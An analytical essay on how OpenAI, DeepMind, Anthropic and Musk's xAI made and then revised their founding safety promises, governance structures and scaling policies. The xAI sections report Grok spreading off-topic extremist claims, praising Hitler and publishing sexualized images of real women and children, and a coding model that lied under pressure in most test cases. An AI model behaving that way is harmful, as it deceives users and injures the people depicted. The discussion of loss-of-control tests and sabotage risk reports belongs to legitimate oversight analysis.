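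The lawyers who picked these documents were arguing about corporate structure and money, so they had little reason to include a long discussion of technical safety if one existed. Readers have disagreed about how much this explains the lack of such a discussion in the documents. One commenter on Habryka's archive concluded that no careful discussion of risk takes place at this level. Another replied that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and had both met him at least once in 2015, and that OpenAI's founders had talked at length about such questions from the start. Altman also had a reason to emphasize safety when he wrote to Musk in 2015 that it should come first, because he was asking a rich man who feared AI to join his project.

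The founders' distrust of Hassabis is harder to explain. He too had warned about AI, and in January 2017 he and Musk both signed the Asilomar principles, which call on developers to cooperate. Yet that September Sutskever and Brockman described Hassabis as a possible dictator, without giving a reason. In Habryka's copy of the January 2018 email, Brockman says Hassabis originally created the Partnership on AI, an industry group meant to encourage cooperation, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". OpenAI's published version omits the remark. The people who said they feared a race were therefore partly racing each other, and each group considered itself the careful developer.

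What the founders gave up is better evidence than what they wrote. Sutskever and Brockman risked losing Musk, their main donor, when they objected to his terms, and they did lose him. Musk gave $38 million and took no equity, even when OpenAI offered it. According to Brockman's notes, he complained of having supplied 70 percent of the cash. But he could have afforded to give much more. In his November journal, Brockman recorded a conversation with Zilis about where the billions would come from. According to that entry, Musk would not risk his own fortune because he was not going to give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?"

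## Founding promises and safety rules at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

In April 2018, two months after Musk left its board, OpenAI published a charter on how it would behave as AGI came closer. DeepMind's founders had already negotiated conditions with Google. Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, later wrote the most detailed rules of the three. OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their promises in public, so anyone can compare the old and new wording. Google has never published the terms on which it bought DeepMind, and outsiders know them only from interviews and press reports.

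### OpenAI's openness and its charter

OpenAI's oldest promise was openness. In December 2015 the founders announced a lab whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and whose patents, if any, would be "shared with the world". They were already more guarded in the charter, where they predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or the data and computing power used to train it, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that the founders had been wrong about openness.

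He had made the safety argument to Musk privately in January 2016, so researchers who joined that year because of OpenAI's openness may not have known that it expected to become less open. Critics of the GPT-4 release said outside scientists can't check a model properly without knowing what went into it. OpenAI has since released some models with downloadable weights, so it has changed this promise rather than dropped it.

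In the most unusual clause of its charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI said it must be at the cutting edge itself, because it thought safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

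Keeping that promise would have been extremely expensive, but OpenAI was to judge whether each of its terms was met. Seven months earlier Sutskever and Brockman had described Hassabis as a possible dictator, so they were very unlikely to count DeepMind as value-aligned. Anthropic was a better candidate. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Anyone who believed him would have thought the promise's two-year trigger was nearly met, but OpenAI kept competing.

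In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the promise. Euronews (2026) compared them with the charter and concluded that the company would no longer step aside. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. This is a real objection to the old clause, because if everyone stops competing with the leader, the leader alone ends up with AGI. But OpenAI's founders had the same fear in 2017 and wrote the clause anyway.

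Journalists have paid more attention to a smaller change, the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the removal with OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the wording year by year and dated the cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced the statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That sentence closely follows the mission in the 2018 charter, so the missing word is weak evidence that OpenAI's intentions changed. The dropped promise to assist a rival is much stronger evidence, because keeping it would have required OpenAI to act.

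### Who controls OpenAI

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the non-profit and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. That cap was twice the multiple Altman had been considering a year before. OpenAI said it created the for-profit arm because it needed billions of dollars for computing.

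The cap on returns was also supposed to make OpenAI safer. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in early 2023, presented the cap and the promise to assist a rival as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. It argued that with limited returns, "we aren't incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had dropped both the cap and the promise.

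OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Altman had said in May that a cap made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many. This doesn't answer OpenAI's own 2023 argument that a cap reduces the incentive to release something dangerous for profit. Having many strong rivals gives a company more reason to take that risk, and unlimited returns add to the temptation.

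Under the old arrangement, the non-profit's board controlled all of OpenAI. Its directors owed their duty to the mission, most of them held no shares, and investors had no vote. The board could dismiss the chief executive and decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. After that decision, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology would stop covering new systems.

The board used its main power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying without details that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and now regretted it. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left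 the board.

The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate Altman's dismissal, concluded that a breakdown in trust had caused it, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. People nonetheless often describe the dismissal as a fight about safety. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account is compatible with WilmerHale's, because a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it about safety has both a trust problem and a safety problem. The non-profit had complete legal control throughout, but it could not withstand pressure from its own staff and Microsoft, which supplied its computing power.

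Since October 2025 the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of the public benefit corporation and can replace them. It received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and the right to more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. It gave up its claim to everything above the cap. OpenAI had first planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped this plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

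The attorneys general also obtained some protections that the old structure lacked. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders. The non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Critics say that most directors sit on both boards, so the foundation would largely be supervising itself. OpenAI has kept non-profit control in law, and a state official can now try to enforce parts of it, but nobody knows whether the new board could survive a conflict like the one in 2023.

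### OpenAI's safety team and safety framework

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. This excluded any compute secured later, and OpenAI was buying chips quickly, so a fifth of its 2023 supply would become a much smaller share of the total.

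Even so, the team does not seem to have received the promised fifth of computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests and never came close to providing a fifth. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. That may be a reasonable way to organize research, but it does not justify breaking a promise of a specific amount of computing power within a year.

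OpenAI has a better record on its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and safeguards must come before a more capable model. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to score each model for dangerous abilities and release it only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers and said it would handle that through its rules for users. It also allowed itself to "adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had also quietly cut a requirement to test specially adapted versions of its models.

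Three months later OpenAI decided to treat a new agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology, and turned on the safeguards it had prepared for that level. This was much like the checkpoint Altman had proposed in 2015, since OpenAI had set a threshold in advance and changed its practice on reaching it. However, OpenAI made the assessment itself, and no regulator was involved.

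### DeepMind's terms with Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders insisted on two conditions, an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy a year later that the board was part of the purchase agreement. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that the parties had signed an agreement under which the ethics board, rather than Google, would control any AGI that DeepMind built.

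On paper, this condition went further than anything in OpenAI's charter because it bound the owner. But Google never named the board's members, and the board seems to have done very little. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board met at SpaceX in August 2015 and that Musk attended. Four months later, Musk helped launch OpenAI as a rival to the company he had been advising. Google has not publicly explained what became of the board, so the condition counts as dropped without a stated reason.

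The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Hassabis and DeepMind's other leaders had spent years seeking more independence through a legal structure like that of a non-profit, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. According to the newspaper, a Google council made up mostly of senior executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In April 2023, under pressure from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory.

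In 2017 Hassabis signed the principle that superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than one organization. His attempt to get DeepMind out of one company's control is good evidence that he meant it, especially since he made the attempt privately. But when it failed, he stayed and took a bigger job. The ban on military use also failed, and in February 2025 Google withdrew its own wider pledge against weapons work.

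Google DeepMind's current safety rules are in its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. The framework sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as biology, cyberattacks and AI research. A model that reaches one of these levels could do severe harm without extra protection. The company tests models for early signs that they are approaching a level, and prepares security measures and limits on use. In February 2025 it added that some of these measures were "recommendations for the industry collectively" and that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. In September 2025 it extended the framework to AI that could manipulate people on a large scale and to some models used only inside the company.

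Critics have mostly complained about disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the main safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a commitment it had made at a government summit in Seoul. Google replied that it had tested the model and that the first release was experimental.

### Anthropic's founding aims and its trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted a company more serious about safety. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it usually did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By holding it back, Anthropic gave up a chance to launch before ChatGPT, which came out that November and made OpenAI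 famous. This is strong evidence that Anthropic was willing to put safety ahead of commercial advantage.

Anthropic did not keep to this approach for long. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, saying the models set new industry benchmarks, and people who believed the company had promised not to push the frontier forward felt misled. Anthropic's defenders correctly answered that the published wording expressed a wish and contained no promise about releases.

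Amodei (2026) gives a fuller explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are workable and rivals copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. He thinks this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The theory is plausible, and Anthropic did hold back early on, but Amodei has not shown that the improvement in rivals' safety outweighs the speed that Anthropic adds. Anthropic no longer holds to its original aim of not accelerating progress, although Amodei argues in the same essay for slowing the whole field.

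Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Since 2023 it has had a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to stop investors from controlling the board. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company and gain the right to choose a majority of its directors over time. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic disclosed at the start.

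The trust has less say over the safety rules. In 2023 Anthropic said its board would approve any change to them after consulting the trustees, and that is still the procedure. According to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), in April 2026 the company gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. By then Anthropic had dropped its most important promise. The trustees had a right to give their opinion on that decision but could not veto it.

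### The promise to pause

That promise was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework by any frontier lab. Anthropic (2023) modeled it on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's models at the time were at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) and showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 protections if, for instance, it substantially raised the risk that misuse would cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

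Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model in training each time its effective computing power grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning while the danger point was still about a sixfold increase in computing power away. If a test gave the warning and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. If a model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock it away and consider deleting it. When it announced the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety procedures fall behind.

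The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules because of others' behavior only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with reckless AI development. Ordinary commercial competition did not qualify, and Anthropic could loosen the rules only after consulting governments.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy a model unless the company could keep risks "below acceptable levels". It also loosened many of the details. Anthropic now required its staff to argue that a model was safely below each threshold, instead of fixing the tests in advance. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, after missing the old deadline by three days in the previous year. Anthropic itself reported that lapse and several others, and judged that they had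 posed minimal risk.

The second version, published in October 2024, also had a much wider exception that made the promise depend on what competitors did. The exception was in a footnote, which remained in the May 2025 edition. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would also publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

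Anthropic carried out the central part of the policy once, in May 2025, when it applied the ASL-3 protections to a new model even though it could not be sure the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. The protections included filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Test results had been ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some protections needed at higher levels were also beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which considers security against the most capable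 state hackers "currently not possible". A version of the race argument underlay these reasons: if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The table compares the first version with version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Subject | September 2023 | July 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
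| Pausing | "we commit to pause the scaling" if safety measures fall behind | "we would strongly consider pausing", with firm promises in two situations only | Dropped as a general promise |
| Careless rivals | Other companies' dangerous models do "not mean it is acceptable for ours" to be dangerous | Anthropic "cannot commit" to its industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally" | Reversed |
| Paying for a pause | "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" | No equivalent | Dropped |
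| Defining the next danger level | Before training a model at the current one | Detailed lists for future levels are "overly rigid" | Dropped in March 2025 |
| ASL-3 protections | In place before a model needs them | "maintain or improve" them | Kept, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard in May 2025 |
| Reporting on risk | Publish test results where possible | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Strengthened |

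Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in only two narrow situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level is well protected, and it promises to match their protections. Neither covers a careless rival close behind, which is what people concerned about a race fear most. Anthropic remains free to stop voluntarily, as it made clearer in April, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it delayed its next model's release in November.

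In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* blamed profit incentives and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all lacked a robust commitment not to release AI they judged highly dangerous.

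Anthropic's defenders reply that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One commenter there answered that Karnofsky had always been clear, but that in almost every conversation other Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. If that is accurate, the defenders' reply is weak, because Anthropic let people rely on a firm commitment and fell back on a looser reading when it changed course.

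The most careful outside assessment is *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they argued that keeping the rule and using the exception would have given the company a reason to play down how dangerous its models were. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly and publish risk reports than to keep a promise Anthropic would not honor. They still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the transparency, and they thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if it really believed that no company could act alone.

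Williams and Freund are probably right that an honest weak rule is better than a strong one nobody intends to follow. But this is a much better defence of the new policy than of the old promise. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it specifically ruled out using their dangerous models as an excuse for its own. By 2026 one of its executives was telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. The main change since 2023 was that the government help Anthropic had hoped for had not come.

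### When the promises changed

The need for funding best explains the changes to OpenAI's structure. The company did not claim to have learned that AI was safer than it had thought. It created its capped-profit arm in 2019 because a charity could not raise billions. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in spring 2025, could cut its contribution sharply if the conversion was not finished by the end of that year. OpenAI finished the conversion on October 28, 2025.

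Money explains Anthropic's case less well. The company had announced a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks before it dropped the promise to pause, so it was not short of cash then. However, taking that much from investors also makes it harder for a company to stop.

Competition mattered at all three companies, but usually as a general pressure rather than through particular releases. DeepMind's merger after ChatGPT is the clearest exception. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a framework that let them relax some protections if rivals did not adopt similar ones. None of them pointed to a rival that had already made this necessary. Anthropic loosened its rules in its 2026 policy while conceding that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

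When tests in 2025 suggested that models might help people make biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI followed their existing rules and added protections. Anthropic based some of the smaller revisions to its rules on what it had learned about testing. But the evidence behind its largest revision suggested greater danger, since Anthropic said it could no longer make a strong case that the biological risk was low.

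Anthropic also tended to change its rules shortly before they would have constrained it. It had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training a model that needed ASL-3 protections. It withdrew that promise at the end of March 2025, less than two months before it first applied those protections, though it added some new danger thresholds in the same revision. In May, eight days before it launched the first model with ASL-3 protections, it removed more kinds of malicious insider from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to cover, arguing that they did not significantly affect the risk.

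The same thing happened in 2026. On February 10 Anthropic wrote that its newest model could not yet fully replace a junior researcher at the company, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The policy then in force required Anthropic, if a model could do this, to show how it had reduced the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

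This pattern could have an innocent explanation, since people find out that a rule is badly designed when they first have to apply it. Anthropic also continued to publish reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. But a developer that writes its own rules, interprets the tests and can revise both just before they apply is only loosely constrained by them, even if it is sincere each time.

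## What Musk's AI company did after he called for a pause

In 2017 Musk told US governors that only a regulator could make every AI team pause. In March 2023, with no such regulator in place, he joined researchers and executives in signing a letter that asked AI companies to pause voluntarily. He had registered his own AI company less than two weeks before the letter's date.

### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

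*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter dated March 22, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by "all key actors", and for governments to impose it if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. The letter said decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilization "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". More than 1,100 people had signed by March 29, when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter.

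Musk had formed X.AI Corp. in Nevada on March 9, according to a state filing described in the Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). In April he told Fox News that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. He complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. He also called himself a "big fan" of AI regulation. He announced xAI publicly on July 12. Pastis (2023) noted that Musk had often warned about AI but had never before entered the field on his own.

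The timing looks bad for Musk. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI and barely affected a newcomer, which could have spent the six months catching up to that level. But Musk told a conference in France in June 2023 that he had never counted on a pause and had simply wanted to say "for the record" that he thought the labs should pause, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. This answers the charge that he was trying to slow his rivals, but it also makes his signature, by his own description, a statement of opinion that committed him to nothing.

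xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023. Pixel Envy's *Grok This* argued that, on a pedantic reading, this did not breach the letter, because seven months had passed and Grok was no more powerful than GPT-4. That is right, and since no other lab had paused, Musk had no agreement to break. The shared safety protocols are a better test, because xAI could have started on those without waiting for anyone.

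### How xAI grew

xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that state law required such a company to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish the results. By May 2024 xAI had given up this status, according to *xAI (company)*, an encyclopedia article. That same year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose.

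OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, raised xAI's structure at the trial in April 2026. Musk testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and when Savitt asked whether that risk applied to xAI, he answered "Yes", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He said he objected only to turning a non-profit into a for-profit company, not to for-profit AI companies in general. That distinction is reasonable in a lawsuit about charity, but it doesn't address the safety risk. The judge had also told Musk's lawyers that, despite the dangers he described, he was creating a company "in the exact same space", Fortune (2026) reported.

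xAI says it built its first large data center, Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024, then doubled it from 100,000 to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. The company ran gas turbines there before it had air permits for them, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need permits. The county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025, despite objections from residents worried about pollution. Musk also sent xAI and his social network X many chips that Tesla had ordered. *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 he told employees the company would have a shot at leading the market if it survived the next two to three years.

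### Safety rules and safety reports

At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks. In February 2025, xAI released a draft that would apply only to "future models not currently in development", so it did not cover any version of Grok then available (xAI, 2025). On the date given on the draft, xAI and other investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. xAI planned to update the draft within three months but missed its May 10 deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*).

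Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, which leading labs usually publish with a new frontier model. xAI published its first such report and its final framework in late August. The framework covers two kinds of danger, malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025).

Musk had been warning about loss of control over AI since 2014. xAI's main test for this danger was MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. xAI would release a model if it lied in fewer than half of the test cases. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. The objection is fair, because a model could answer every question honestly and still act dangerously.

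xAI did not keep even to this limit. About a week after publishing the framework, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. It explained that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its rule. The explanation might have justified a separate rule for coding models, but xAI had not written one. A high score for lying under pressure was also an odd result for a company founded on truth-seeking.

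Drew noted in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that California's new transparency law would require the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. xAI (2025) rewrote its framework with that law in mind and dated the new version December 31, the day before the law took effect. The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) followed a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and included offensive hacking and harmful manipulation among the risks.

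The safety reports have improved as well. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) describes tests for loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking and manipulation. xAI was slow and careless while its safety rules were voluntary and did more once governments had written requirements. This fits Musk's 2017 argument for a regulator.

### Grok's failures

In May 2025 Grok began telling users on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization. In July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a faulty update, which included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland's government said it would report the chatbot to the European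 Commission.

A more serious failure followed around the turn of the year, when X users got Grok to undress women and children in photographs and Grok posted the pictures publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. The British communications regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations the same month. X first limited image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and he accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

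None of this resembles the catastrophes in the early warnings, and other companies' chatbots have also misbehaved. But in July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions, which led to behavior the company said it had not intended. If a developer cannot predict how a short instruction will affect a chatbot, there is little reason to trust that it can choose the character of a superintelligence. The image scandal suggests even less care, since people had been abusing image generators in this way for years.

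Three members of xAI's small safety team had announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal, CNN reported in January 2026. The next month an anonymous former employee told The Verge that safety was dead as an organization at xAI. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at his companies. Several co-founders also left, but their exits may have had more to do with the state of the business. In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

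SpaceX bought xAI in February, and the unit became SpaceXAI in July (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). Before SpaceX went public in June, several safety groups warned in a letter that xAI's poor safety record could complicate investors' view of the combined company, WIRED reported. Two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, co-founded one of the groups.

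### "Before other companies did"

In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. Musk then spoke to Cursor's staff for the first time. The Information reconstructed his remarks from accounts by five anonymous insiders, and Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* summarized its report. Musk reportedly said xAI had fallen behind and he wasn't used to losing. He also reportedly said AI was sure to become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to "build the technology before other companies did".

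Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Companies will go on making AI more capable whatever Musk does.
2. AI will eventually become too capable for people to control.
3. Whoever builds that AI first will have a lasting influence on how it behaves.
4. Musk's company would use that influence better than its rivals.
5. By joining the race, Musk does not make things worse, for example by leaving everyone less time for safety work.

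The reported remarks contain only the first two premises and the conclusion. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) asked why it matters whether Musk builds AI first if nobody will be able to control it.

A decent answer is that shaping an AI is different from controlling it. Parents can't control their grown children, but upbringing still matters. An AI that no longer takes orders might keep the goals its developers gave it, so a developer who expects to lose control has a strong reason to choose those goals. Musk's 2023 case for truth-seeking AI suggests why he might want to build it before a rival does. If he can make the first uncontrollable AI deeply curious about humanity, it may keep people around, while a rival's AI may not.

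Even this version leaves a lot unexplained. Curiosity about something doesn't imply kindness towards it, since scientists sometimes harm the laboratory mice they study. Grok's record is also poor evidence that xAI can give an AI the character it wants. And Musk admitted that he was behind, so he was more likely to make the leaders hurry than to overtake them.

Musk's own account of OpenAI is the best evidence that joining the AI race can do harm. In July 2026 he told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that OpenAI had in turn produced Anthropic, and that these steps had "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention", according to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He concluded that one could be sad about this "or join the club". Since his first counterweight accelerated AI by his account, Musk should at least explain why xAI would be different.

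### Renting chips to Anthropic

Musk was meanwhile helping a rival stay ahead. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the first Memphis data center, which has more than 220,000 chips. 新智元's *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google had signed a similar deal at about $920 million a month.

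The arrangement with Anthropic grew quickly. By November, Anthropic's securities filings showed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing power, according to *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that renting chips to the two companies now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that Musk told staff to care most about how much money each chip earned.

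Musk's opinion of Anthropic has varied widely. In September 2025 he said it could never win, and early in 2026 he called it misanthropic and hypocritical. In July, two months after the first deal, he said he had been "clearly wrong" about the company and that nobody had released a model as good as its best (Zimmermann, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026). By November he was mocking it again, over the possibility that it would create the superintelligence it feared (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, 2026).

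The joke applies at least as well to Musk, who was building AI he expected nobody to control and renting Anthropic the chips to do the same. The rentals are hard to reconcile with his remarks at Cursor. If it matters who builds uncontrollable AI first, he should be very reluctant to supply chips to the company he thinks is winning. He might reply that Anthropic would find chips elsewhere, or that the rent pays for Grok. Both replies are plausible, but they are ordinary business reasons, which suggests he does not treat being first as a matter of survival.

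### Musk's record by the three tests

Musk's beliefs about AI risk have stayed fairly consistent. In the July interview he said that people would probably no longer be in charge within ten years, and that the risk from AI and robots was "not zero". When the interviewer asked whether he still put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, he talked about the eventual death of the universe. He also called abundance the most likely outcome, but this was not a new retreat, because he had already said in June 2023 that a good outcome was most likely. His attitude to the danger has changed more, since he now chooses to "look on the bright side". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that this choice conveniently serves his interests.

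Musk's remedies have become much weaker. In 2017 and 2023 he wanted governments to be able to stop every lab, and in 2024 he supported a California safety bill. But in July 2026 he proposed that leading labs hold a call every few weeks and give one another a week or two to inspect new models. Governments would act only if a company ignored a problem. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was safe to release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). That difficulty is real, but regulators also face it in aviation and medicine. xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which the other leading American labs already shared information about threats.

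In the same interview he said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". Two months later he endorsed slowing down.

Musk's conduct is the weakest part of his record. In his defence, he says he stayed out of AI "for the longest time", failed to slow it down and joined only when he saw that nobody could stop it. The first claim is hard to accept because he co-founded OpenAI, tried to run it in 2017 and then proposed folding it into Tesla. The rest is more convincing, because no single company can stop AI development. But that justifies joining the race only if the developer is careful, and xAI published its safety rules later than its main rivals and broke its own limit within about a week.

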